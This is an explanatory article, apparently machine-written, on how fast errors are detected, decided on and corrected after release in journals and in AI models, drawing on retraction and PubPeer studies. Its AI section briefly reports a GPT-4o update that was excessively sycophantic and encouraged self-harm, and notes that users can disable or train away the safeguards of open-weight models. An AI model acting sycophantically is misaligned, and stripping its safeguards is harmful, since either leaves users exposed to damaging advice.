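# How fast and how far errors are corrected after release, in science and in AI

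## The stages of correction and how they are measured

Reviewers read a manuscript before a journal publishes it, and developers test an AI model before they release it, but neither group can check everything, and some errors come to light only once people are using the result. Scientists and journals correct these errors through published criticism, correction notices and retractions, while AI developers mostly update or withdraw their systems.

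The correction lag is the time from the release of a flawed output until the people who rely on it have the correction. It has three stages. Detection runs from release until someone able to report the fault has noticed it. Decision runs from the first report to an official action: a retraction notice for a paper, a fix or withdrawal for an AI system. Propagation is the time the correction then needs to travel to copies, citing works and users. Writing D, J (for judgement) and P for the three durations, the lag is

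$$L = D + J + P$$

The sum treats noticing an error and reporting it as one event. A reader may wait months before reporting a doubt, but the public record doesn't show when the doubt began, so in practice D includes that wait. Separating the stages is useful because different people control each one. An editor who works quickly still can't correct a fault that nobody has reported, and a prompt retraction does little for a doctor who never hears of it.

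### What happens to a flawed paper

Researchers send a paper to a journal, whose editor asks a few specialists to review it. If the editor accepts the paper, the journal publishes it with a permanent identifier, usually a DOI, and other researchers begin to cite it. Criticism after publication is called post-publication review. It can come as a letter to the journal, a failed replication or a comment on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers.

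PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions* explains how the site works. Users can comment on any publication with a recognised identifier, anonymously if they like, but they must argue from publicly verifiable information. They can point out a duplicated image in the paper but can't rely on a friend's story about dirty glassware in the laboratory, so the site is a poor fit for whistleblowers with inside knowledge. Moderators can take up to a week to approve an anonymous comment. They forbid allegations of misconduct but do not review the science. The site alerts the paper's authors automatically, and the thread stays up whatever the journal later does. A PubPeer comment is therefore good evidence that someone had noticed a possible problem by a certain day, but weaker evidence that the problem is real, and no evidence that an editor has heard of it. Each study must choose whether to start the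 decision clock at the comment or at the first letter to the journal, and this choice shifts time between D and J without changing L.

*Corrections and Version Control*, a set of rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), reserves corrections for errors of fact and leaves disputes about methods or interpretation to letters, online forums and new papers. If an error doesn't change the conclusions, the journal publishes a notice detailing the changes, posts a new dated version and archives the old ones. If an honest mistake changes the results, the journal can use retraction with republication, in which a corrected paper replaces the original, provided the underlying science seems valid and the new version passes another review. An editor may reasonably decide that a correction isn't warranted for a paper more than about ten years old, since its authors or data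 may be out of reach.

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Journals seldom delete the paper itself. *Retractions in cancer research* (Bozzo, Bali and colleagues, 2017) found that, of 571 retracted cancer papers, journals had removed only 53 and had left 167 online in their original form without a watermark. A retraction also does not prove fraud. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. Science Editor's summary, *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*, lists grounds that include fabrication, plagiarism and unverifiable authorship, but clear evidence that the findings are unreliable is enough. A review article can also qualify if its conclusions rest on papers that journals have since corrected or retracted.

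COPE tells editors to publish a retraction as soon as possible once they are convinced the paper is seriously flawed, even if its authors won't cooperate or a university investigation is unfinished. COPE sets no deadline, and Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports a disagreement about that. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the time needed to decide varies too widely to fix a limit. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has identified many problematic papers, called the wording too vague and wanted notices published within a few weeks of a decision to retract. Grey seems right on this narrow point, because Chescheir was describing the time needed to reach a decision, while Grey wanted to limit the time between the decision and the notice.

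While an inquiry continues, a journal can publish an expression of concern, a notice that the paper is in doubt. COPE recommends one when the concerns are substantial and credible but the journal lacks the information to choose between correction and retraction, or when resolving them will take several months. The inquiry may clear the paper or lead to a correction or retraction. Sometimes the concerns can't be resolved and the notice stays permanently.

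Most research on how long correction takes draws on the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref, a registry of scholarly identifiers, acquired in September 2023 and made public. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, staff update it every working day from publishers' websites, searches and tips from readers. Each record gives the paper's publication date, the date and type of the notice, and the reasons for it. The database covers corrections and expressions of concern less thoroughly than retractions. It also has no column for the date someone first noticed or reported the fault, so subtracting the publication date from the notice date gives only the sum D + J. A journal that took four years to act on a complaint looks the same as one that acted within a week on a fault that had gone unnoticed for four years.

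### What happens to a faulty AI model

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, with software to run it. A hosted model's file stays on the provider's servers, where the user's app sends each question and gets an answer back. The provider can retrain the model, change the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or add a filter. Once the change is live on all the servers, every new question goes to the altered system. Replacing a faulty version with an earlier one is called a rollback. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. People outside the company found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one.

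Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and keep running the model. Its developer can release a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but copies stored locally or posted elsewhere still work. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that has more than three million downloads a month and could not be rolled back. Users can also disable a safety filter shipped with an open model, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

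P can be close to zero for new questions to a hosted model, but for some copies of an open-weight model propagation never ends. A downloaded model stays as it was, much like a PDF on a reader's hard disk after the journal posts a retraction. It is less clear which kind of model makes errors easier to detect. The provider of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, which the developer of an open-weight model generally cannot, but outside researchers can study and test an open-weight model far more freely.

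### Counting exposure

Lag alone gives a paper nobody reads the same weight as one that thousands of people use. Exposure, the total number of uses of a flawed output made without its correction, allows for this. Let u(t) be the rate of use at time t after release. Let c(t) be the reach of the correction, meaning the share of uses at that time that carry or heed it. Then

$$E = \int_0^{D+J} u(t)\,dt + \int_{D+J}^{\infty} \bigl(1-c(t)\bigr)\,u(t)\,dt$$

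Exposure includes every use before the official action and, after it, only the uses that miss the correction. This slightly overstates exposure where a journal has published an expression of concern, since some readers already have a warning. P does not appear in the formula because c(t) already includes its effect. If the correction reached everybody at once, c would jump from 0 to 1 at time L, and exposure would be all use up to L. Real corrections reach some people quickly and others never, so a single flawed paper has many different lags.

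Suppose a hypothetical paper is cited ten times a year for eight years. Its journal takes two years to detect the error and another year to decide to retract the paper. After the retraction, one citing paper in five acknowledges it, so c is 0.2. The paper receives 30 uncorrected citations in the three years before the notice and 0.8 × 10 × 5 = 40 in the five years after, for a total of 70. The table shows totals for different values of speed and reach.

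| Years until retraction | Reach afterwards | Uncorrected citations before retraction | Uncorrected citations after retraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| 3 | 80% | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 80% | 20 | 12 | 32 |

Retracting a year sooner prevents only two citations when reach is 20%, because most authors would have ignored the notice anyway. At 80% it prevents eight. If use (u) and reach (c) are constant, the number of uses prevented by acting earlier is c × u × the time gained. For a hosted model, c can be close to 1 for new questions, so each day cut from D + J can prevent almost a full day's faulty answers. For an open-weight model, the gain depends on how many people install the repair.

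The citation count is crude because it gives a passing mention in an introduction the same weight as a citation that supports a treatment recommendation, and it leaves out people who read a paper without citing it.

### Medians, hazards and censoring

Many corrections come quickly, but a few take a very long time. Hsiao and Schneider, in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that about 55% of retractions in a set of more than 7,700 biomedical papers came within two years of publication, while some took much longer. A few twenty-year cases can pull the mean far above the typical time, so researchers usually report the median, the time by which half the items have been corrected.

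A harder problem is that many items are still uncorrected when the study ends. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medicine uses for times to death or relapse, such cases are right-censored, meaning that the true time is unknown but longer than the time observed. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) defines the method's two basic quantities. For corrections, the survival probability S(t) is the chance that an item is still uncorrected at time t, and the hazard is the rate at which items still uncorrected at that time are corrected. If 100 flawed papers are uncorrected at the start of a year and journals correct five of them during it, the hazard is about 5% a year. At a constant hazard h, the median wait is ln 2 ÷ h, or about 14 years in this example. A hazard that falls with age produces a longer tail, and the ICMJE's leniency towards old papers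 is one reason to expect that in medicine.

The usual estimate of S(t), the Kaplan-Meier curve, uses censored cases for as long as anyone has observed them. At each time when events occur, the running estimate shrinks according to

$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1})\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

where n_j is the number of items still under observation and uncorrected just before that time, and d_j is the number that then have the event. The median is where the curve crosses one half.

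The method can yield a median even when most cases are still open. For *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025), Shivantha, Au and colleagues wrote to journals about 891 suspect papers and recorded the date of any decision. They also had the date of each first email, so they could measure J on its own. Only 263 papers had a decision by April 2024, yet the estimated median was 38 months. The abstract describes this as the median for papers with a decision, but according to the methods section, the estimate also includes the 628 pending papers. The team had reported 621 of the 891 papers in 2022 or later and so had followed them for at most 28 months. Beyond 28 months, the curve is based only on the 270 papers reported earlier. The median is therefore sound only if journals treat the newer complaints much as they treated the older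 ones. This is a version of the general assumption that censoring is unrelated to what happens next.

Measured correction time also depends on when the clock starts. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts each citation's clock once the paper is both retracted and present on the Wikipedia page, because the study is about propagation. It compares groups by hazard ratio, where a value above 1 means faster correction. For citations flagged by a bot, it counts the time before the flag as unflagged. Counting that time as flagged would have made the bot look slow, since a citation has to stay uncorrected long enough for the bot to find it.

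### Why average time to retraction understates persistence

Suppose ten seriously flawed papers appear on the same day. Over the next ten years, journals retract four of them, after one, two, three and six years. The average time to retraction is three years, but that average leaves out the six papers that have not been retracted. Counting each of those six as ten years raises the mean to 7.2 years, which is a minimum. The median for all ten papers is more than ten years.

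A database of retractions has this defect because a paper enters it only when it is retracted. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes truncated cases, which are absent from the data, from censored cases, which are recorded without an end date. It notes that dropping censored cases amounts to truncating the data and makes delays look shorter than they are. Growth worsens the bias because recent cases, which can only have short delays so far, make up a larger part of the data. Retractions are growing fast. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of papers that end in retraction doubles about every 5.6 years.

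In the cancer survey, Bozzo and colleagues found an average time to retraction of almost 24 years for papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for those from 1995 to 2004 and 2.3 years for those from 2005 to 2014. These averages would fall even if journals had not become quicker, because newer papers had had less time to be retracted. They searched in August 2015, when a paper from 2012 could not have shown a lag of more than four years. Bozzo and colleagues interpreted the falling averages as a trend towards faster retraction, and journals may well have become quicker. A fairer test would compare the share of each year's papers retracted within, say, five years, using only years with at least five years of follow-up.

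Venturini and colleagues took a precaution of this kind by ending their count with papers from 2021, although their data ran to October 2025. This makes their estimate of how many papers journals retract more reliable. However, their median lag of about two years describes only the retracted papers, about 0.12% of those published in 2021. Nobody knows how many of the rest are seriously flawed. Survival analysis cannot estimate the number because it requires a list of flawed papers to follow, and that list cannot include papers whose flaws nobody has noticed. Studies that begin with a complaint can therefore measure J quite well, but any estimate of D is based only on faults that someone eventually found.

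## How often public criticism of a paper leads to a correction

Journals seldom look for faults in papers they have already published. *Ten Years later* traces who checked the publications of one research group with known misconduct and multiple retractions, which gave publishers a strong reason to check the rest. Publishers checked only three of the publications (1%) without an outside complaint, and universities checked 21 (7%). Thirty-two journals had published at least two of the affected papers, but none checked the others unasked after receiving a complaint about one.

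Detection therefore depends mostly on readers. Some are specialists who notice a problem while reviewing the literature, as Shivantha and colleagues did. Others are sleuths, volunteers who search published papers for duplicated images or impossible numbers. In *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (2026), an editor-in-chief says that reports of suspicious articles often come from whistleblowers. Authors also find their own mistakes, but *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* reports that some who tried to correct or retract their work found the journal slow and reluctant.

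### Public and private complaints

Paul Brookes, a researcher at the University of Rochester, accidentally collected data on both public criticism of papers and complaints emailed privately to journals. From July to December 2012, Brookes anonymously ran a blog, Science-Fraud.org, to which people emailed allegations about life-science papers. About three-quarters of the allegations concerned western blots, images that show which proteins a sample contains. Brookes checked the allegations with forensic image software and posted those about 274 papers. Legal threats closed the site in January 2013, leaving allegations about another 223 papers documented but unposted.

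Brookes (2014), in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature correlates with enhanced corrective action*, compared papers whose alleged data problems had been publicized online with papers whose alleged problems had not. By December 2013, journals had retracted 16 of the publicized papers and corrected 47, or 23% altogether. They had retracted two of the unpublicized papers and corrected five, or 3.1% altogether, about a seventh of the rate for publicized papers.

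The public and private sets of papers had similar numbers of suspect images per paper and of papers per laboratory, and they came from journals of similar standing. Brookes would have posted the private set too if the site had survived, so nobody had picked the best cases to post. Even so, in PeerJ's *Interview with an author Paul Brookes*, he called a causal interpretation tempting but pointed to a number of caveats.

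The private papers were almost three years older on average, and the US Office of Research Integrity generally doesn't investigate misconduct more than six years old. They also reached Brookes later, so journals had 11 to 13 months to act on them, compared with 12 to 17 for the public ones. That gap is too small to explain much. Retraction Watch's *Does publicly questioning papers lead to more corrections and retractions?* repeats a more serious concern from *Nature* that the later allegations may have had weaker evidence. Outsiders can't check, because Brookes withheld the list of papers for legal reasons.

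It is also unclear whether the journals knew about all the allegations that were kept private. In some cases, Brookes had only his correspondents' word that they had copied their allegations to journals, universities and funders. If some of those emails never arrived, the study partly compares journals that were told of a problem, if only by a blog post, with journals that were not.

Counting papers also exaggerates the difference between the public and private sets, because one university inquiry can lead to corrections of several papers from the same laboratory. Journals acted on at least one paper from 28 of the 75 laboratories in the public set (37%) and 6 of the 62 in the private set (10%), about a fourfold difference.

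Private complaints can succeed much more often than 3% of the time. Shivantha and colleagues emailed journals with detailed concerns and wrote again if they had no reply after six months. Of the 351 papers they first reported in 2022, 70 (20%) had a retraction, expression of concern or correction by April 2024. Of the 199 they reported in 2023, 16 (8%) did. These were clinical papers with different kinds of fault, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of Brookes's private complaints failed because they were anonymous tips that nobody followed up. Publicity probably does help, but the sevenfold estimate is likely too high.

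### What follows a comment on PubPeer

Wager and Veitch (2017), in *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems*, asked editors whether they had learned anything from PubPeer. They classified all 177 comments on research papers in *BMC Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* from October 2013 to the end of 2016, which covered 99 articles. A third contained little beyond a link to another site. Seven comments alleged fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, or mentioned investigations into such misconduct, and five pointed out errors, mainly wrong trial registration numbers. They judged that only these 12 comments, on nine articles, might require the journal to act.

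The journals had issued three corrections and two expressions of concern, but the editors hadn't seen the PubPeer comments and had generally heard of the problems from other sources. Someone who looked only at the dates could have wrongly credited PubPeer with all five. The sample is small and comes from three clinical journals in PubPeer's early years, when most of its critics were writing about laboratory biology, so it can't show that editors elsewhere ignored the site.

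*How do journals deal with problematic articles* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2023), the largest count of journals' responses, found that a notice had been issued for 21.5% of the 14,290 articles whose comments on PubPeer alleged a fault that could warrant one. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós collected PubPeer threads in March 2019 and January 2020, removed comments posted by bots, and sorted 17,244 articles by keywords in the remaining comments, with 88% accuracy in a manual check of 4,000 comments. They looked for notices on PubPeer, in the Retraction Watch database and in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers.

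| Fault alleged on PubPeer | Articles | Share with any notice |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing fraud, such as plagiarism or fake peer review | 1,698 | 29.4% |
| Honest error | 408 | 21.1% |
| Manipulation of images or data | 10,989 | 20.5% |
| Methodological flaw | 1,195 | 19.2% |
| All four | 14,290 | 21.5% |

The share was 4.3% for articles where commenters discussed only the methods or interpretation. Notices are therefore much more common when the allegation is serious, but the same pattern would appear if editors had learned of the faults elsewhere. The matching also appears to ignore whether the comment or the notice came first, and some PubPeer comments only report an earlier retraction.

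The type of notice doesn't always match the allegation. For alleged manipulation, journals published corrections about as often as retractions. Some of these images may have been honest mix-ups, but Ortega and Delgado-Quirós also suggest that journals may replace a troublesome image to avoid retracting the paper. How often journals publish notices also varies widely. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had published them for 38% of its 751 suspect articles, and *Oncotarget* for 13% of its 407.

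Recent papers had had less time to receive a notice, so Ortega and Delgado-Quirós fitted a straight line to the shares for earlier publication years and extended it to papers from 2019, which gave 34%. This is a reasonable guess at the eventual figure, but it assumes that the earlier trend continued.

How to interpret the 21.5% depends on which complaints deserve a notice. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós reclassified the comments that Wager and Veitch had collected and decided that 31 articles needed action, not nine. There were five notices, so the response rate is 16% if 31 articles needed action and could be as high as 56% if only nine did. Most of the difference between the counts comes from 20 articles criticised for their methods. The ICMJE's rules favour the narrower count because they leave disputes about method to letters and further papers, unless a faulty method invalidates the results.

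Scientists can also dispute a published result by citing it in their own paper and reporting a different finding. In *Data for "Self-correction of science"*, Bordignon (2020) assembled 72,069 articles to compare such citations with PubPeer comments. The articles came from engineering journals, *Science*, two cancer journals, and three authors with many retractions. The citation analysis covered only the 45,811 articles with at least one citation in Scite, a service that identifies citations contradicting the cited work. Contradicting citations were very rare. Retracted or corrected articles had more PubPeer comments than other articles, but no more contradicting citations.

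That makes PubPeer a better sign of trouble than the citation record, but it doesn't establish that the comments led to the notices. Bordignon chose two of the journals for their high retraction rates and the three authors for their retracted work. Once an author is notorious, readers go through everything else they have published.

### Counting back from retractions

In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), psychologist Dorothy Bishop started with retracted papers and looked back for earlier criticism. Bishop took the 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025, and read their PubPeer threads to see which had begun before the retraction. Bishop had expected 10% to 20% of the papers to have such a thread, but 58% did.

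The ten most active commenters with a stable name or pseudonym each posted the first comment on 9 to 50 of the papers, and together they accounted for 27% of all the retractions in the sample. Their share could be higher, since some people use a new pseudonym for every post and early comments carried only labels such as "Peer 1". If so few volunteers find so many of the faults in prominent papers, detection could slow noticeably when two or three of them stop.

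In Bishop's sample, 58% of the retracted papers, or 464, had an earlier comment on PubPeer. The share of commented papers that journals retract is a different figure and could be far lower. If PubPeer users had criticised 1,000 highly cited papers in all, journals would have retracted 46% of them. If they had criticised 10,000, it would be under 5%. The sample can't show which is closer, because it excludes criticised papers that journals did not retract.

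A comment posted before a retraction may not have caused it. The same person may also have written to the editor, or the journal may already have been investigating. Bishop answers sceptics by saying that publishers dislike retracting papers and don't do it lightly. This is a good argument that the criticisms were sound, but it doesn't show that the publisher heard about them through PubPeer. The figure also shouldn't be applied to ordinary papers, because papers with 100 citations have many readers, whereas publishers often retract little-read papers in large batches after uncovering organised fraud.

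### Letters to the editor

The traditional way to criticise a paper in public is to write a letter to the journal that published it. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, read the policies of 330 journals, the 15 with the highest impact factors in each of 22 fields. Only 207 (63%) accepted letters, commentaries or online comments about their papers, including two of the 15 mathematics journals. *How Do Psychology Journals Handle Postpublication Critique?* found that 23% of a random sample of psychology journals accepted such critiques in 2023, compared with 38% of prominent ones.

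Journals that accept criticism often limit its length and timing. Among those where Hardwicke and colleagues found numerical limits, the medians were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. Medical journals were the most willing to print criticism but set the strictest limits. *The New England Journal of Medicine* allowed a letter of 175 words within three weeks, and *The Lancet* allowed 250 words within two. A reader can raise an obvious objection in that space but can't present a reanalysis of the data, and many faults take longer than three weeks to find.

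COPE's *Is there a time limit for submitting a critique of a published article?* says that editors are ethically bound to act on concerns about a paper's integrity whenever they arrive, even after a journal's deadline for letters. The journal *Neurology* exempts possible errors in data from its eight-week limit. At other journals, a late critic can still write to the editor privately, but other readers won't see the criticism while the editor considers it.

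Hardwicke and colleagues then sampled 2,066 research articles from 2018 in the journals that accepted criticism. The journals had linked 58 published critiques to 39 of these articles (1.9%). Two of the critiques led to a correction. The original authors replied to 44 critiques and insisted in 41 of those replies that their conclusions were unchanged.

Only two of the 58 items led to a correction, but most did not report the kind of error that a correction notice is meant to fix. Forty-five questioned the interpretation of results, and 51 contained no new data or analysis. Hardwicke and colleagues also could not count the letters that editors rejected, some of which may have reported real errors.

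When a critical letter is the only remedy, it matters whether people who use the paper see it. In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) matched more than 3,000 critical letters to the papers they criticized in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* journals. They found no evidence that a letter changed how often other researchers later cited the paper. The letters received only a small fraction as many citations as the papers did, mostly from researchers on closely related topics. People in more distant fields, who are least able to spot the weakness themselves, tended to miss the criticism.

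Chen and colleagues also found that critics tend to target highly cited papers. In *PNAS*, the average criticized paper ranked above 68% of comparable papers for early citations, though in *Physical Review Letters* it ranked above only 54%. This is a sensible use of critics' time, because a fault in a heavily used paper does more damage. But it also means a fault in a little-read paper can last for decades because nobody competent has checked it.

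### The dispute over anonymous comments

PubPeer lets critics comment anonymously. Its founders, the neuroscientist Brandon Stell and the brothers Richard and George Smith, also stayed anonymous from the site's launch in late 2012 until 2015, according to Science Integrity Digest's *PubPeer a website to comment on scientific papers* (2019).

Opponents of anonymous criticism argue that it lets people make false or malicious claims without consequences. Sarigiannis (2025), in *An expert criticism on post-publication peer review platforms*, warns that people can use such sites to undermine colleagues, suppress opposing views or advance their own interests or those of an organisation. Sarigiannis also sees a growing "hyper-skepticism" that raises doubts but adds little understanding. *Redrawing the frontiers in the age of post-publication review* lists known abuses of online forums, including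 one person posing as several critics and critics posting more weak objections than an author can answer. An accused author can't tell whether an anonymous critic is a rival. Brookes reports that many journals refuse on principle to answer anonymous complaints, partly to avoid helping competitors sabotage one another.

The founders replied, in a description of the site on RealClimate, that the people best qualified to criticise a paper work in the same small field as its authors, who are probably reviewing the critics' own papers and grant applications. In one anecdote from Brookes's paper, a reviewer found fabricated data in a manuscript and the journal rejected it, but another journal published it with some of the bad data still there. The second journal's editor would not raise the matter with the authors unless the reviewer agreed to be named. The reviewer refused because the lead author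 sat on a panel that judged the reviewer's grant proposals.

There is little evidence on how often anonymous critics are wrong, despite the heated argument about them. Bishop checked 345 PubPeer comments on papers from British universities and found that all of them followed the site's rule about facts and verifiable information. A comment can follow the rule and still be mistaken, and Bishop saw some that authors had convincingly rebutted. In Wager and Veitch's sample, four of the seven comments about misconduct were vague and offered no evidence. Most of the useful criticism in that sample came from signed comments, including 26 of the 29 comments about methods. PubPeer had imported many of these from PubMed Commons, a comment system that required real names. At least in clinical medicine, then, many people were willing to sign a technical criticism, though far fewer signed an allegation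 of fraud.

Much of the dispute over anonymous criticism is less relevant to the most common kind of complaint. If a commenter points out that two panels in a figure are the same photograph, an editor can compare them without knowing who noticed. The critic's identity matters when a claim rests on what someone saw in the laboratory, but PubPeer's rules already exclude such claims. A journal that ignores a checkable allegation because it is unsigned may miss an error that a reader has already found.

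### The share of flagged papers that get a notice

Starting with a list of faulty papers and counting how many are later corrected avoids the main problem with Bishop's method. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) did this in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, after abandoning a review of treatments for brain injury following a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They inspected 608 articles by eye and with image-matching software, and 250 looked suspicious. They dropped seven after hearing from authors or editors, or after a closer look. Aquarius posted the problems on PubPeer under a real name and also reported them to the journals or publishers.

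By the end of July 2025, almost two years after the first post, journals had acted on 81 of the remaining 243 articles, or a third. They had corrected 55, retracted 19 and issued expressions of concern about seven. Aquarius and colleagues attribute 69 of the 81 notices to their own reports, which is better evidence that criticism causes corrections than any comparison of dates. It doesn't isolate the effect of publicity, because the journals also received the complaints directly. In nine of the 55 corrected articles, the team found new problems or old ones that the journal hadn't fixed.

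| Study | Papers flagged | How critics raised the problem | Time for journals to respond | Share with any notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookes, private set | 223 | Anonymous emails, reportedly copied to journals | 11 to 13 months | 3% |
| Brookes, public set | 274 | The same, plus a blog post | 12 to 17 months | 23% |
| Ortega and Delgado-Quirós | 14,290 | PubPeer comments | Varied | 21.5% |
| Aquarius and colleagues | 243 | PubPeer comments and reports to journals | Up to two years | 33% |
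| Shivantha and colleagues, all papers | 891 | Emails to journals | Up to six and a half years | 26% |
| Shivantha and colleagues, papers reported by the end of 2021 | 270 | Emails to journals | At least 28 months | 54% |

Except in Brookes's private set, between a fifth and a third of flagged papers had a notice when the researchers stopped counting. Shivantha and colleagues' older complaints led to notices more often, which suggests that the figures are low partly because notices take time. Time doesn't always help, though. In July 2019 another group of critics reported 172 clinical trials by a single research team to 65 journals and 20 publishers, according to slides published by the US National Academies. Five years later most of the problematic papers had still not been retracted, and some publishers had responded with "editors' notes" that don't appear in PubMed, where a doctor would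 look.

Papers are much more likely to receive a notice after an official finding of misconduct. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite two earlier studies of papers that investigators had judged fraudulent or named in misconduct cases. In those studies, 73% and 83% of the papers had a notice.

Where anyone has recorded journals' decisions on flagged papers, the journals cleared few of them. Of the papers on which Shivantha and colleagues received a decision, journals cleared 30 and published a notice for the other 233. Some of the complaints still pending may be weaker, and editors may have settled the easy cases first. For most other flagged papers, outsiders can't tell whether the journal dismissed the complaint or neglected it, because journals rarely announce that they have investigated a paper and found nothing wrong.

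## How long journals take to retract a paper

Journals that retract a paper typically do so about two years after publishing it. Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, analysed 25,480 retracted research articles from the Retraction Watch database, covering 1923 to 2023. The median time to retraction was 21 months (640 days), and the mean was almost three years (1,045 days). Journals retracted a quarter of the papers within 285 days and another quarter after more than 1,387 days. The slowest retraction came 81 years after publication.

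The standard deviation was 1,225 days, which is larger than the mean. Since time to retraction can't be negative, this indicates a long tail of slow cases, which pulls the mean far above the median. The mean is still useful for estimating exposure, because multiplying it by the number of papers gives their combined time before retraction.

### Why the published figures differ

Other median times to retraction range from six weeks to more than four years, partly because each study covers a different mix of papers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions from 1997 to early 2026.

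| Publisher | Retractions | Median days to retraction | Mean days to retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS | 1,080 | 1,568 | 1,825 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 940 | 1,465 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 818 | 1,142 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 758 | 982 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 651 | 908 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 | 1,081 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 | 1,100 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 480 | 541 |
| ACM | 354 | 189 | 200 |
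| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 | 64 |

The three publishers with the shortest times mostly retracted papers in bulk. IEEE and ACM are professional societies for engineering and computing, and almost all their retractions are of conference papers. ACM made 347 of its 354 retractions in a single quarter of 2021, when it withdrew two whole conference proceedings. Hindawi retracted thousands of articles in 2023 after discovering that they came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts to researchers who need publications. One investigation can lead a publisher to retract thousands of recent papers at once, so many of the times are short and similar. Hindawi and IEEE together account for 47% of the retractions in the comparison, so any pooled figure depends heavily on whether a study includes them. Joëts and Mignon, for example, left out conference papers.

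Journals usually take longer to retract papers for misconduct than for honest error, but mass retractions can reverse that difference. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found a mean of 1.42 years for misconduct and 2.33 for error. In 2023, journals retracted 271 of the 408 papers it covers, and 222 of those 271 had appeared the year before.

PLOS, at the other end of the table, has a median of 4.3 years, but slow editors may not be the reason. About a third of its retractions involve duplicated images, which readers may not spot for years. A publisher that reviews its old papers and retracts the faulty ones will also have a longer median than one that ignores them.

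Some studies also count papers that publishers withdrew almost as soon as they appeared. In *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine*, the median time to retraction was 477.5 days for all papers, 0 days for those labelled "withdrawn" and 701 days for those labelled "retracted".

Trends over time are the hardest figures to interpret, because recent papers have had less time to be retracted. Venturini and colleagues found that the median delay fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years for those of the last decade, and took this as a sign of faster detection. But by the end of the data, a paper from 1992 could show a delay of up to 33 years, and one from 2018 a delay of at most seven. The falling averages in Bozzo and colleagues' cancer survey have the same weakness. Suppose that journals always retract a third of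 flawed papers after one year, a third after five and a third after fifteen. In 2023, the mean delay would be seven years for retracted papers from 2000, three years for those from 2015 and one year for those from 2021, even though journals had not become any faster.

The figure for 1992 may also be unusually high. Journals retracted far fewer papers in the 1990s than they do now, and many faulty papers from that time were retracted only after retraction became common. With a median delay of 21 years, the typical retraction came in about 2013.

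The same problem affects the estimate by Joëts and Mignon that time to retraction falls by 7% with each later year of publication. Researchers had already raised it in a 2013 analysis in *PLOS ONE*, according to Palmer in *Retractions Occurring More Quickly*. They found that the average time to retraction had dropped from 49.8 months for papers published before 2002 to 23.8 months for those published afterwards, but warned that some recent papers needing retraction might not have come to light.

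Grouping papers by the year they were retracted largely avoids this bias, because papers retracted in any given year can be of any age. *Retractions in Rheumatology*, which appears to group them this way, found median times to retraction of 21 months in 2000–2009, 16 months in 2010–2019 and 17 months in 2020–2023, with no significant change. The study covers only one specialty, but it gives reason to doubt that journals have become dramatically faster.

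### What speeds or slows a retraction

In most fields, the time to retraction varies with the type of fault. The table compares honest error with misconduct in the nursing, veterinary and rheumatology studies and in *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*. The figures are medians, except for nursing, where they are means.

| Field | Months to retraction for error | Months to retraction for misconduct |
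|---|---|---|
| Brain and spinal tumours | 7 | 28 |
| Veterinary medicine | 9 | 30 |
| Rheumatology | 13 | 18 |
| Nursing | 28 | 17 |

The tumour study has only 15 papers in its error group, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Joëts and Mignon found the same tendency across all fields when they estimated each factor's effect with the others held constant. Problems with data lengthened the time to retraction by 51% compared with papers whose recorded reason was withdrawal. Plagiarism lengthened it by 12.5%, while faulty referencing shortened it by 17%. They attribute the longer delay for data problems to the difficulty of investigating them. That is plausible, but these problems could also take longer to discover, because people who fabricate data try to hide it, while authors who find an honest mistake can report it themselves. The database doesn't record when a complaint was made, so it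 can't be used to separate these explanations.

Retractions took 16% longer when the journal or publisher had investigated. Editors probably investigate the harder cases, so skipping the investigation might not save that time.

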